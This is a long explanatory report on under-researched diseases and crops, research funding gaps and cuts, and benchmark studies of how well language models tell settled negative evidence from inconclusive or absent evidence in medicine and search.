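The main record of spending on diseases of poverty is G-FINDER, a yearly survey of funders. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) reports a total of $4.17 billion for 2023, nearly $650 million below the 2018 peak. HIV, tuberculosis and malaria received 80% of the money that went to specific diseases, with $1.269 billion going to HIV alone. Six diseases received less than $2.5 million each: leptospirosis, scabies, Buruli ulcer, mycetoma, yaws and trachoma. Leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that people catch from animal urine, received the most of the six after its funding doubled to $2.4 million. Trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness, received nothing.

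The G-FINDER survey covers the development of new drugs, vaccines, tests and similar products, according to Impact Global Health. It excludes research on how to deliver existing treatments, and epidemiology unrelated to a new product, so its zero for trachoma in 2023 doesn't mean that nobody studied the disease that year. Several studies could address the best schedule for an old antibiotic, for example, without appearing in the survey.

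A second record, the World Health Organization's Global Observatory on Health R&D, tracks grants. WHO's *Investments on grants for biomedical research* (2026) covers 13 funders in 2023. Organisations in the United States received 91% of the money, while recipients in low-income countries received 0.2%, or about $60 million. Part of this imbalance arises because the US National Institutes of Health supplied 89% of the recorded money, while the Gates Foundation and the European Commission had not sent in their data.

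The breakdown by disease needs even more care. Among neglected tropical diseases, the largest sum, $89 million, is listed under noma, a rare gangrene of the face that mainly strikes malnourished children. Dengue, which infects many millions of people a year, has $54 million. The noma figure is probably a matching error, because software assigned each grant to the first disease name it recognised in the title or abstract, and WHO warns that some grants will be misclassified. NIH's spending tables have a similar problem. Text mining sorts projects into 332 categories, and one project can count in several of them, according to NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026).

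### Orphan crops

Plant scientists call a plant an orphan crop when many people depend on it locally but it gets little research or international trade. Agriculture has no equivalent of the DALY, so the size of the gap depends on the measure used. One measure is crop area. According to FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency, wheat covered roughly 220 million hectares in the early 2020s, maize 200 million and rice 165 million. Cassava, a starchy root, covers about 30 million. Fonio, a West African cereal with tiny grains, covers about 1 million, and Bambara groundnut, an African legume, covers less.

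Cassava ranks higher on the list if crops are compared by the number of people who eat them instead of by hectares, since it is a staple for roughly 800 million people. It drops again if they are compared by protein, because the root contains very little, whereas Bambara groundnut seeds are about one-fifth protein. Even the denominator is hard to find for tef, Ethiopia's main cereal, because FAO's world tables include it among "other cereals", although Ethiopian farmers grow it on about 3 million hectares.

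The institutions that breed crops for poor countries initially focused on maize, wheat and rice. CGIAR, the international network of public agricultural research centres, has a centre for maize and wheat in Mexico and one for rice in the Philippines, both dating from the 1960s. Its centres in Nigeria and Colombia have long worked on cassava, so cassava is less of an orphan crop than tef or fonio, neither of which is the main crop of any CGIAR centre.

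Breeders also have better tools for some crops than for others. With a genome sequence, they can look for the genes behind a trait and select seedlings by a DNA test instead of waiting for a harvest. Scientists published draft sequences for rice in 2002 and maize in 2009, but not for tef until 2014 or fonio until 2020. A crop's importance doesn't fully explain these dates. Bread wheat is a major crop, but it had no full reference sequence until 2018 because its genome is about five times the size of the human one.

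An empty search for trials of a common fungicide would thus be surprising for wheat and unremarkable for fonio.

### Why research passes some subjects by

Lack of profit is a large part of why some diseases have been studied little. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues cite an estimate that companies pay for about 60% of the world's health research. Sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease spread by tsetse flies, almost always kills without treatment. In the late 1990s doctors still treated it with melarsoprol, an arsenic compound that killed about one patient in 20. They had lost a less dangerous alternative in 1995, when the company that produced it gave it up as unprofitable, as Anderson (2026) recounts in *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers*.

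Public funders do not appear to fill the gaps that companies leave. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues compared papers from 23 large drug companies with all papers on the same diseases, most of which come from public institutions, and found surprisingly similar priorities. The companies may influence public laboratories by paying for some of their work, but the similarity could also arise because both serve the same rich countries.

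Rich countries have 16% of the world's people and 10% of its disease burden, but they produce close to 80% of the research papers. They even produce 58% of the papers on diseases found almost only in poorer countries, though these make up just 3% of their output. For infectious and parasitic diseases, *How does academia respond to the burden of infectious and parasitic disease?* found that the 40 countries with the highest burden per person are all in Africa, while the five that publish most are the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Brazil and India. Research on diseases of poor countries therefore depends heavily on decisions by foreign donors, and a donor with a fixed budget can give more to one disease only by giving less to another.

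Career incentives can also steer scientists away from diseases of poorer countries. Papers on diseases of rich countries receive 18% more citations than the average for their field and year, while papers on diseases almost confined to poorer countries receive 16% fewer. The gap also appears in middle-income countries such as China and India, where a researcher may gain more recognition by studying a disease that matters less at home. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues call this explanation very speculative. They also found that prestigious journals publish papers on poor countries' diseases at least as often as papers on other diseases, which counts against the explanation because many evaluation schemes in middle-income countries reward researchers for the journals they publish in rather than for citations.

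Research also tends to stay on subjects that are already being studied. Scientists are reluctant to abandon a programme they have built, new scientists take years to train, and funders want applicants with a record in the subject. Schmallenbach and colleagues looked for a delayed response to changes in disease burden and found none, even after ten years. Existing data and tools make the next study cheaper, as the crop genomes do, but they aren't enough alone. Sickle cell disease was the first disease whose molecular cause was understood. But cystic fibrosis, whose gene was found only in 1989, had a drug aimed at the underlying fault by 2011, with heavy investment from a single large charity.

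Some of the apparent neglect comes from how studies are counted. Web of Science, the database behind many of these figures, underrepresents research from poorer countries. Fonio grows mainly in French-speaking West Africa, and some of the work on it appears in reports written in French, which an English search will miss. In that case s looks lower than it is because the reader's coverage is incomplete.

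In a 2010 article, the sociologist Scott Frickel and colleagues used the term "undone science" for research that institutions leave unfunded, incomplete or ignored, although social movements or civic groups think it worth doing. Most unstudied questions don't fit this definition, because nobody has thought of them or cares about the answer. It does apply when residents near a factory ask for measurements that no agency makes. In such cases the studies are missing because of who sets the research agenda, which is no reason to think the residents are wrong.

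### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Funding for neglected diseases was falling before the large cuts to American aid. PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* (2026) reports a drop of nearly $97 million in 2024, the third consecutive annual fall, while many candidate products were reaching the expensive stage of human trials.

In 2025 the US government dismantled USAID, its foreign aid agency. *U.S. Government Officials Discuss Efforts to Advance Global Health Priorities* (Davis, 2026) reports that this halved the malaria funding of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which then broke up its division of parasitic diseases and malaria. Some of the division's work moved elsewhere in the agency, and a core malaria group remains. The end of USAID also closed most of the university programmes through which American scientists worked with partners abroad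 on crops such as sorghum, millet and legumes.

Rogin and Young (2025) reported that the administration had also cut more than $1 billion in NIH grants so far that year, including one for a study of sickle cell disease. Research spending at the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), a non-profit developer, fell by 23% in 2025. Anderson also quotes a senior German research official who told such developers in 2026 that good work would no longer guarantee them funding.

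The effect on the balance between diseases is still mostly a projection. Among papers led from outside North America, US public money had supported 41% of those on HIV and other sexually transmitted infections and 25% of those on respiratory infections and tuberculosis. In a simulation by Schmallenbach and colleagues, withdrawing that support over five years left the mismatch between research and disease burden 25% higher than it would otherwise have been. This can't yet be checked against the official tables, because NIH has published no estimates by disease for 2026 or 2027, and some of the apparent falls in 2025 come from a new counting method (NIH, 2026).

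The cuts also change what it may mean when a trial in a public register never reports a result. A missing result used to suggest a disappointing outcome that went unpublished, but now the trial may have lost its grant halfway, which has nothing to do with whether the treatment works. For trials that were running in 2025, readers need to check whether the register lists the study as completed or terminated, and the reason for any termination.

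### Settled questions in neglected fields, and the reverse

All of these counts describe whole topics, and a neglected topic can still contain settled questions. Trachoma had no product funding in 2023, but randomised trials in whole communities had already shown that mass treatment with the antibiotic azithromycin reduces infection. Funding can also fall because of what research has found. Impact Global Health finds that funders often cut back after regulators approve a product, and companies halved their spending on HIV vaccines in 2023 after a late-stage candidate failed in two trials.

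Sleeping sickness is still a neglected disease, but the Democratic Republic of the Congo has had a registered cure for it since June 2026. The cure is acoziborole, a single dose of tablets developed by DNDi and the drug company Sanofi. The main trial had only 208 patients and no comparison group. That would be thin evidence for most treatments, but it is much stronger here because sleeping sickness is almost always fatal when untreated. In sickle cell disease, doctors have had good evidence for the drug hydroxyurea since the early 1990s, but Farooq and colleagues cite a study suggesting that only 25% of eligible adults receive it. Those patients need better care more than they need another trial of whether the drug works. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues make the same point about complications of childbirth, for which many women can't get effective treatments that already exist.

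A large literature can also leave obvious questions open. Rice is among the most studied plants in the world, but in a 2019 article Tommaso Ciarli and Ismael Ràfols compared three decades of rice research with what countries needed from the crop and found some of the clearest mismatches in human consumption and nutrition. If a language model's confidence in an answer depended on the amount of text about the topic, it would be too high for rice and too low for trachoma.

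Pregnancy is the most familiar gap in medicine, because drug trials usually exclude pregnant women. The gap exists even for HIV, which receives more research money than any other disease in the G-FINDER survey. US regulators approved the HIV drug dolutegravir in 2013 based on large trials, but its safety around conception remained almost untested for years. In 2018 researchers in Botswana reported serious defects of the brain or spine in 4 of 426 babies whose mothers were taking it when they conceived, compared with about 1 in 1,000 with other HIV drugs. Several health authorities advised women who might become pregnant to avoid it. After thousands more births, the rate with dolutegravir was about the same as with the other drugs.

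## Can models tell "no effect" from "no evidence" in medicine?

A Cochrane review records how far research has got on a question, so researchers can compare its conclusion with a language model's answer to the same question. Three research groups did this in 2025 and 2026. One had models answer from memory, one gave them the relevant studies, and one let them search the open web. None of the groups had a separate answer for treatments that nobody has tested, such as treatment C. Their results mostly show whether models can tell treatment A, where good trials ruled out a worthwhile effect, from treatment B, where a small trial settled nothing.

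### Answering from memory

Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, drew about 8,530 questions from the abstracts of Cochrane reviews published since 2010. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "no evidence" without looking anything up. GPT-5, then one of the leading models, got 67.8% right, and the much smaller GPT-4o-mini got 60.3%. Always answering "yes" would have scored 60.6%, slightly more than GPT-4o-mini, because "yes" was the correct answer to 5,167 of the questions.

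It is more informative to score each possible answer separately. For "no evidence", the usual measures are:

precision = correct "no evidence" answers ÷ all "no evidence" answers the model gave

recall = correct "no evidence" answers ÷ all questions where "no evidence" was correct

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a model's "no evidence" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of questions whose correct answer is "no evidence" that the model answers that way. F1 combines the two into one score that stays close to the lower of them. A model that answered "no evidence" to every question would have a recall of 1, but a precision of only 0.12 and an F1 of 0.22.

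| Correct answer | Questions | GPT-5 precision | GPT-5 recall | GPT-5 F1 | GPT-4o-mini F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5,167 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| No | 2,309 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| No evidence | 1,054 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

GPT-5 answered "no evidence" to about 1,300 questions, more than the 1,054 for which this was the correct answer. It was right about 390 times, and on the other 910 or so questions the review had reached a conclusion. Wang and Chen interpret the low score as a sign that the model doesn't express uncertainty often enough, but these numbers suggest that it does so too often and usually on the wrong questions. GPT-5 still did better than chance, since picking 1,300 questions at random would give an F1 of about 0.14. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.18, not far above its equivalent chance score of 0.12.

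The answer key also has weaknesses. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote each question and its correct answer from the abstract. When Wang and Chen checked 100 of these pairs by hand, 86 fully matched the review and 6 were partly correct. A random sample of 100 would include only about a dozen "no evidence" items, too few to judge how reliable the key is for those items.

The key also combines B and C. Wang and Chen built it with "not enough evidence" as the third answer, which covers both weak trials and no trials. But the prompt they print lists that answer as "No Evidence", without defining it. A model that took the label literally would use it only for C, and would be marked wrong on every question like B.

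In one example, GPT-4o-mini mistook a real effect for no effect. It was asked whether drugs that stop platelets clumping reduce deaths among people with intermittent claudication, a leg pain caused by narrowed arteries. The model answered "no" and said the drugs do not significantly reduce deaths, but the review had reported a risk ratio of 0.76, with an interval from 0.60 to 0.98. The model also made the reverse mistake. On questions drawn from clinical guidelines, it got only 31.6% right when the correct answer was "no". For example, it answered "yes" to a question about adding dry needling to physical therapy for neck pain, although the guideline stated that this "provides no added benefit".

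### More citations, better answers

GPT-5's accuracy rose from 59.1% for the least-cited reviews to 79.1% for the most-cited. Neither the age of the reviews nor the size of the field seems to explain this. Accuracy didn't rise steadily with age, and it was no higher in areas with more Cochrane reviews. GPT-5 was most accurate on tobacco, drugs and alcohol (74.6%) and least accurate on health and safety at work (52.1%).

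This is a concern for neglected diseases, where reviews probably attract fewer citations. However, citations measure how much attention a review received, not how much research it covered. Reviews that find a clear benefit may also be cited more, and GPT-5 was far more accurate when the correct answer was "yes" than when it was anything else. Some of the rise could therefore come from a larger share of "yes" answers among the most-cited reviews.

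GPT-5's estimated accuracy was 93.2% when it was given the abstract of the right review. Wang and Chen extrapolated that figure from 500 questions the model had previously missed, apparently assuming that it would still get the others right. Even so, models seem to be good at reading a conclusion someone else has written. The midwifery students who read Cochrane summaries did much worse, although they had to choose from six statements and the model from three answers. Three abstracts from a search of PubMed, a database of medical papers, raised GPT-5's estimated accuracy to only 75.2%.

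### Answering with the studies supplied

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can reach the reviewers' conclusions from the original studies. The test, MedEvidence, has 284 questions that people wrote from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. The models received abstracts or full texts of the studies and chose between five answers: "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". "Uncertain effect" means that the reviewers analysed some data but could not reach a conclusion. "Insufficient data" means that no study had enough data to analyse, or that there were no studies.

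DeepSeek V3 scored highest of the 24 models, with 62.4% correct, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. Models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower", somewhat worse when it was "no difference" or "insufficient data", and worst when it was "uncertain effect". The better models seldom chose "uncertain effect" and often confused it with "no difference".

Every model incorrectly answered one question about schools during the COVID-19 pandemic. Pupils and staff who had been in contact with a case could either isolate for ten days or keep attending and take a test every day. The question was whether daily testing led to more, fewer or the same number of infections of any kind, confirmed by a laboratory (PCR) test. There was only one trial, and the Cochrane reviewers judged the effect uncertain because many PCR results for staff were missing and the confidence interval was wide and included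 no effect.

DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", citing a rate ratio of 0.96 (interval 0.75 to 1.22) and reporting that the difference was not significant. That interval allows anything from 25% fewer infections to 22% more. The answer also described daily testing as "non-inferior", which only means that it was not worse by more than a margin set in advance. The rate ratio covered only infections with symptoms, although the question was about all infections. The full article was freely available, but the answer didn't mention the missing tests.

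The same model, DeepSeek V3, did recognise weak evidence in a trial that compared two ways of checking the stomach contents of 87 infants. Two infants in one group and none in the other developed a serious bowel disease. DeepSeek V3 was the only model to answer "uncertain effect", and it pointed to the small sample and the few cases. Those numbers are easy to recognise as too small, whereas in the school trial a reader had to interpret an interval and notice what was missing.

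### When the answer key blurs the difference

The MedEvidence key itself adds to the confusion between "no difference" and "uncertain effect". The annotators marked a question "no difference" if the reviewers had written either "no difference" or "no significant difference". But reviewers could also write "no significant difference" when the effect was uncertain, and the annotators did not have to check the confidence interval. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) calls this confusion the most dangerous error in reading a trial.

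One question was whether closing a small hole in the heart prevents strokes better than drugs do. Three trials had found no significant difference in their main analyses. In one, the result was close to significant (p = 0.08), and the benefit was significant when the researchers counted only patients who had followed the protocol. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect" and was marked wrong, while 16 other models answered "no difference" and were marked right. Trials published in 2017 found that closing the hole prevents strokes in selected patients, so "uncertain effect" was the better answer.

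"Insufficient data" comes closest to C, but the annotators had to supply some studies with these questions. They used studies from the same review that either compared the right treatments without reporting the outcome or reported the outcome for a different comparison. For example, one question was whether at least 12 weeks of computerised cognitive training improves quality of life compared with no training. None of the three studies supplied had measured quality of life. DeepSeek V3 and two other models identified this gap. Polzak and colleagues suspect that the rest used an everyday idea of quality of life instead of looking for a measurement.

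Noticing that a relevant-looking paper doesn't report the outcome is useful, but handling a search that finds nothing is a different skill. Polzak and colleagues also excluded empty reviews, which found no eligible studies, so the test omits the clearest examples of C.

| State of the question | Wang and Chen's answer | MedEvidence answer |
|---|---|---|
| Settled, with an effect | Usually "yes" | "Higher" or "lower" |
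| Settled, without a worthwhile effect (A) | "No" | "No difference" |
| Inconclusive (B) | "No evidence" | "Uncertain effect", or "no difference" if the reviewers wrote "no significant difference" |
| Unstudied (C) | "No evidence" | "Insufficient data", which also covers studies with too little data |

Polzak and colleagues also conclude that models give poor studies too much weight. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every supplied study agreed with the review and 41% of the time when none did, but DeepSeek V3 also judged whether each study agreed, so the method itself produces some of that gap. A better argument for their conclusion is that accuracy rose with the reviewers' certainty of evidence even when the prompt told models to consider each study's design and level of evidence. That prompt helped the five weakest models but reduced DeepSeek V3's accuracy by nearly 20%. Extra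 training on medical text generally didn't help.

Giving models a list of answers to choose from may also make them seem more cautious than they are in normal use. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 MedEvidence questions with clear answers and replaced the treatments, sometimes with an invented word such as "blirbex". Nobody has studied blirbex, so a model answering from memory should say that its effect is unknown. Across the altered questions, the nine models answered "uncertain" less often when they wrote freely than when they picked from a list that included that answer.

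Mo and colleagues then supplied the original trials with the new names inserted, and "uncertain" answers became rare. That is reasonable for blirbex, because a model has no reason to distrust a trial of an unfamiliar drug. But the models also accepted trials of bowling balls and mustard gas. Even when a prompt told them to be sceptical, every model's share of "uncertain" answers was, on average, less than 13 percentage points higher for replaced treatments than for real ones.

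### Answering from the open web

People who ask a chatbot about a treatment seldom supply the studies. Jung, Viana Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, therefore had models search the web and write a paragraph in answer to each question. Their test, SciConBench, had 9,214 questions from Cochrane reviews by October 2026 and gains more every month. To stop models from copying the finished review, the researchers filtered out Cochrane pages, pages with the review's title and search results published after the review. The filters can miss an earlier version of the review under another title, so models may still have seen some of the answers. The first round used 268 reviews published after the tested models' training data ended.

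A paragraph can be partly right, so a program splits it into single statements and another language model compares these with the review. Precision and recall then apply to statements instead of whole questions:

precision = share of the model's statements that the review supports × (1 − share that the review contradicts)

recall = share of the statements in the reviewers' conclusions that the model's paragraph covers

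F1 combines these as before, and Jung and colleagues average it over all the paragraphs. A true statement lowers precision if the review doesn't mention it, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of a paragraph is false. To check the scoring, Jung and colleagues submitted the reviewers' own conclusions for 100 reviews and got 0.95.

OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the best first-round score with the review blocked, 0.337. It scored 0.508 when it could reach the review. GPT-5.1 scored lower when it searched the web with the review blocked (0.300) than when it answered from memory (0.332).

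In September 2026 the researchers tested seven newer models on 185 recent reviews, again with the answer blocked. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol scored 0.411. The other six scored between 0.299 and 0.324, too close to rank confidently. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had an F1 of 0.312. It covered more of the reviewers' conclusions than any other model (a recall of 0.481) but had the lowest precision (0.264). The improvement from 0.337 to 0.411 is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the two rounds used different reviews.

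The first-round contradiction rates may sound worse than they are. Depending on the system and its web access, between 45% and 84% of paragraphs contained at least one statement that contradicted the review. When GPT-5.1 searched with the review blocked, its paragraphs contained about 53 statements each, and 4.5% of those statements were marked as contradictions. If the judging model wrongly flagged 2% of statements at random, about two-thirds of such paragraphs would contain at least one statement wrongly marked as a contradiction. These statements are hard for people to judge too. Two doctors agreed on only 69% of the statements they both checked.

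### How uncertain evidence becomes a confident claim

SciConBench has no separate score for reviews that found weak evidence, so the best information about them comes from individual answers. Jung and colleagues read the full logs of 20 randomly chosen runs. The model made mistakes in drawing its conclusion in 18 of them, and in finding or choosing sources in 6. Some models concluded from "insufficient" or "very uncertain" evidence that the treatment works, even after retrieving the Cochrane review itself. Some also gave precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. Jung and colleagues don't report in how many of the 18 runs the model overstated certainty, so we can't tell from these logs how often it happens.

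The instructions can't explain the mistake. The prompt had asked models to state explicitly when evidence was limited, low quality or inconsistent.

The researchers also examined 30 paragraphs for common types of error. In one, Gemini 3 Pro claimed "high-quality evidence" that the DASH diet, which is rich in fruit and vegetables, reduces both the risk factors for cardiovascular disease and the disease itself. The Cochrane reviewers had found its effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive, with low to very low certainty. Trials do show that the diet lowers blood pressure, and the model seems to have applied that strong evidence to cardiovascular disease as well.

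In another paragraph, o3-deep-research made the opposite error. The reviewers had concluded that surgery to remove a clot after bleeding in the brain may improve recovery and reduce deaths. The model wrote that large trials and meta-analyses of early open surgery had found no significant improvement in survival or recovery. The disagreement may be partly about scope, since the reviewers' conclusion was not limited to early open surgery. But the model's answer also resembles the mistake doctors made about streptokinase.

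Products already in wide use had similar problems. Jung and colleagues put the 268 first-round questions to Google's AI Overview, which appears above search results, and to OpenEvidence, a service for doctors. Neither was blocked from finding the Cochrane review. AI Overview scored 0.384 and OpenEvidence 0.522, but OpenEvidence still left out about half of the statements in the reviewers' conclusions.

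### Old scores and newer tests

Most of the models in these tests are now out of date. GPT-5's F1 of 0.33 on "no evidence" and DeepSeek V3's 62.4% on MedEvidence both date from 2025, so neither shows what current models can do. The SciConBench scores are from September 2026, but they don't show whether gpt-6.1-sol recognises inconclusive evidence better than its predecessors. Both older sets of questions are public, so researchers could easily run them on current models, but they would have to allow for the fact that the questions and answers may since have entered the training data.

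A newer test of stated certainty has a different problem. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to rate the evidence behind clinical claims on a four-level scale. Their ratings were no better than chance. But 96% of the graded claims came from a database of single trials, and their grades depended on how each trial ranked against the others on an automatic bias score. That rank is hard to infer from a short claim alone.

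Tayebi Arasteh's scale also combines the two answers that matter most here. It gives its lowest grade, "very low", to both grade D and grade I recommendations from the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel on screening and prevention. Grade D advises against a service because there is reasonable certainty that it has no net benefit or does more harm than good, while grade I means that the evidence is insufficient. A model that distinguished them perfectly would therefore get no credit for it. Only 122 of the claims came from this panel, so the overall result hardly depends on them.

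*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests more directly whether models can tell a justified "no" from "unknown". The models receive evidence that doesn't support a claim, and must decide whether it is complete enough to answer "no" to the exact question asked.

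## Can models judge whether a search was complete enough to support a "no"?

When a search finds nothing, the right answer may be "no" or "unknown", depending on what the search covered. Database researchers worked out rules for this choice long before anyone asked a language model to make it.

### Two ways to read a missing entry

If a railway timetable lists no train at 3.15, a passenger can conclude that none leaves then, but the same gap in a friend's diary tells the passenger almost nothing. The timetable suits the closed-world rule, which treats anything the source doesn't list as false, while the diary calls for the open-world rule, which treats it as unknown. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter described the closed-world rule for databases in 1978.

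Many sources are complete for some facts and not for others, which calls for a local closed-world rule. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) gives a small working example with an agent that looks for objects in a simulated house. Once the agent has opened a fridge and received a full list of its contents, it may conclude that the apple isn't in the fridge, but not that there is no apple in the house.

The same limit applies to medical literature. A complete list of trials that doesn't mention treatment C supports the answer "nobody has run a trial of C". Concluding from this that C does not work requires the probabilistic reasoning about silence described earlier.

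### When a "no" is justified

*When Absence Is Evidence* states the condition formally. Let S(q) be the scope of the question and S(E) the scope of the evidence, and suppose that nothing in the evidence supports the claim. Then:

answer "no" if the evidence is complete for S(E) and S(q) ⊆ S(E); otherwise answer "unknown"

The symbol ⊆ means that the evidence covers the question's whole scope, including its dates, places, groups of people and types of document. The paper illustrates this with an invented conference, MLConf 2024. The question is whether any paper there, in any track, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. In all three versions of the case, a model sees the same list of titles, none of which contains the phrase.

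| Where the titles come from | Complete for its own scope? | Covers all tracks? | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 results of a keyword search across all tracks | No | Only in part | Unknown |
| Official title index for the whole conference | Yes | Yes | No |
| Official title index for the main track | Yes | No | Unknown |

A literature search is usually more like the keyword search than the official index. In *PatentAgentBench* (2026), agents looked for earlier documents that would invalidate a patent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol found 31.8% of the references that annotators had listed, and no other model running in the same software reached a third. If only one invalidating document existed and it was as hard to find as the average one, a search like this would miss it about two-thirds of the time.

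Well-studied topics are less exposed to this problem. *Inspire* (2026) had agents search for earlier papers that bear on open research problems. The best performer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, had only 21.5% of the papers that annotators had labelled among its ten top-ranked results, but it had at least one labelled paper there for 72% of the problems. So a search will often miss the only paper on a topic, but will seldom miss every paper on a topic that has many. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), which also tests searches for papers that might inspire a project, found that about half of the target papers appeared in none of the agents' search results. These figures may understate how well agents search in medicine, because such papers are probably harder to find than a trial with the drug's name in its title.

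Sometimes a search fails because the index lacks the relevant work, not because the search method is at fault. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes software that checks whether a mathematical result is new. Its developers took twelve earlier works known to contain supposedly new results and looked up each by its exact name in two large theorem indexes. Neither index contained any of them. Most of the duplicated results dated from before 1991 and had appeared in journals, which such indexes cover poorly.

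A thorough search can also have the wrong scope, as an English-language search for research on fonio would.

Agents often stop too soon as well. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026) found that GPT-5 tended to answer before it had collected enough evidence. Some agents then state a false "no". *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) tested agents on questions about large programs. In 14.9% of one design's failures, the agent said that the requested code did not exist, compared with 8.5% for a more elaborate design.

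*From Intent to Evidence* (2026) rewards research agents for inferring that a named report doesn't exist when a broad search finds no reference to it. This inference is sensible under Goldberg's coverage condition for a prominent report, but not for an obscure trial.

### Matched pairs with the same facts

*When Absence Is Evidence* uses a test called CROWN-QA. Its main part has 2,500 pairs of invented cases about student records, grant applications, drug contraindications, legal rules and catalogues such as conference proceedings. Both cases in a pair have the same question and list the same facts, none of which supports a "yes". The evidence covers the whole question in one case, so the right answer is "no", but not in the other, where the right answer is "unknown". In half of the "unknown" cases the evidence is partial, and in the other half it is complete but for the wrong scope. A model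 that always answers "no", or always answers "unknown", gets half the cases right but never both cases in a pair.

The researchers tested three small models: Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, which anyone can download, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They counted two kinds of error. Over-closure is answering "no" when the evidence is too incomplete to support it, and under-closure is answering "unknown" when the evidence is complete enough for a "no".

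With the plainest prompt, the models had to judge whether the absence justified a negative answer without being told the rule. Over-closure was 37% for Qwen, 41% for Haiku and 76% for Gemma, while under-closure was 22%, 12% and 1%. Qwen judged both cases correctly in 43% of pairs, Haiku in 48% and Gemma in 23%. Tossing a coin for each case would give 25%.

The models did better at comparing two scopes than at noticing that a list was partial, although the comparison sounds harder. With the plain prompt, Qwen's over-closure rate was 59% on partial evidence and 16% on evidence that was complete for the wrong scope. The rates were 68% and 14% for Haiku, and 98% and 54% for Gemma.

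### How the evidence describes itself

If every complete source were labelled "complete", a model could pass by looking for that word. CROWN-QA therefore expresses coverage in four ways:

- explicitly, as in "this is the complete list"
- in a paraphrase, such as "the official registry of all" items of some kind
- by implication, through the type of source
- with a distraction, where the text mentions a complete source but doesn't establish that the items shown cover the question

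One pair with implied coverage asks whether MLConf 2025 published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Both versions list the same three titles, none of which contains that phrase. The titles come from "the master index" for the proceedings in one version and from "the highlights digest" in the other. A highlights digest leaves papers out by definition, so the right answer in that version is "unknown".

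The models did best overall when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and either stated the rule or asked for a structured description of the evidence. The next table gives the results for the prompt with the rule and reasoning, on pairs that contrast complete with partial evidence.

| How the text expresses coverage | Qwen: pairs right | Haiku: pairs right | Gemma: pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
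| Explicitly | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| In a paraphrase | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| By implication | 9% | 15% | 6% |
| With a distraction | 33% | 76% | 62% |

Under this prompt, the models were nearly always right when coverage was stated explicitly or paraphrased. When coverage was only implied, they did worse than chance, because they usually answered "no" whether it was complete or incomplete. Across the four main prompts, they recognised implied incompleteness in 0 to 28% of cases and accepted implied completeness in 82 to 100%. The weakness appeared with all four partial source types (activity feeds, update bulletins, highlights digests and briefing summaries) and in all five subject areas, so it was not due to one odd phrase.

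The answer key for these cases is open to some doubt. Saying that a master index "lists these paper titles" doesn't strictly mean that it lists no others, so a careful reader might answer "unknown" to both versions. The labels come from how the researchers built the cases, and the paper gives no human scores for comparison. But the models typically erred by answering "no" for the digest, which is wrong even on this stricter reading.

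Search results more often resemble the digest than a list marked "incomplete". A page of ten hits doesn't usually come with a warning that the database omits older journals, so the implied cases are probably the closest to what a model gets when it searches.

### What better instructions changed

The researchers tried six other prompts. The first told the model to answer "no" only if the evidence was complete for the exact scope of the question. The next three added to this rule, one at a time, step-by-step reasoning, advice to answer "unknown" when in doubt, and a second call in which the model reviewed its first answer. The last two replaced the answer with a certificate, in which the model described the question's scope and what the evidence covered, then stated whether the evidence was complete for the question. A program converted that final statement into "no" or "unknown".

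Each cell below gives over-closure first and under-closure second.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
| Rule | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| Rule and step-by-step reasoning | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |
| Rule and advice to abstain | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |
| Rule and second look | 9% / 42% | 17% / 13% | 52% / 2% |
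| Certificate | 20% / 14% | 13% / 11% | 56% / 2% |
| Certificate and step-by-step reasoning | 25% / 4% | 18% / 7% | 40% / 2% |

In *When Absence Is Evidence*, prompting with the rule and reasoning raised the share of whole pairs that Haiku got right from 48% to 80%, and Gemma's share from 23% to 71%. The paper's conclusion that prompting moves errors around instead of removing them understates these gains. The conclusion fits the advice to abstain much better, since that advice lowered over-closure and raised under-closure in all three models. It also fits the second look, which made Qwen far more cautious but no better at telling partial sources from complete ones. Qwen then answered "unknown" for 58% of the implied partial sources, but also for 46% of the implied complete ones.

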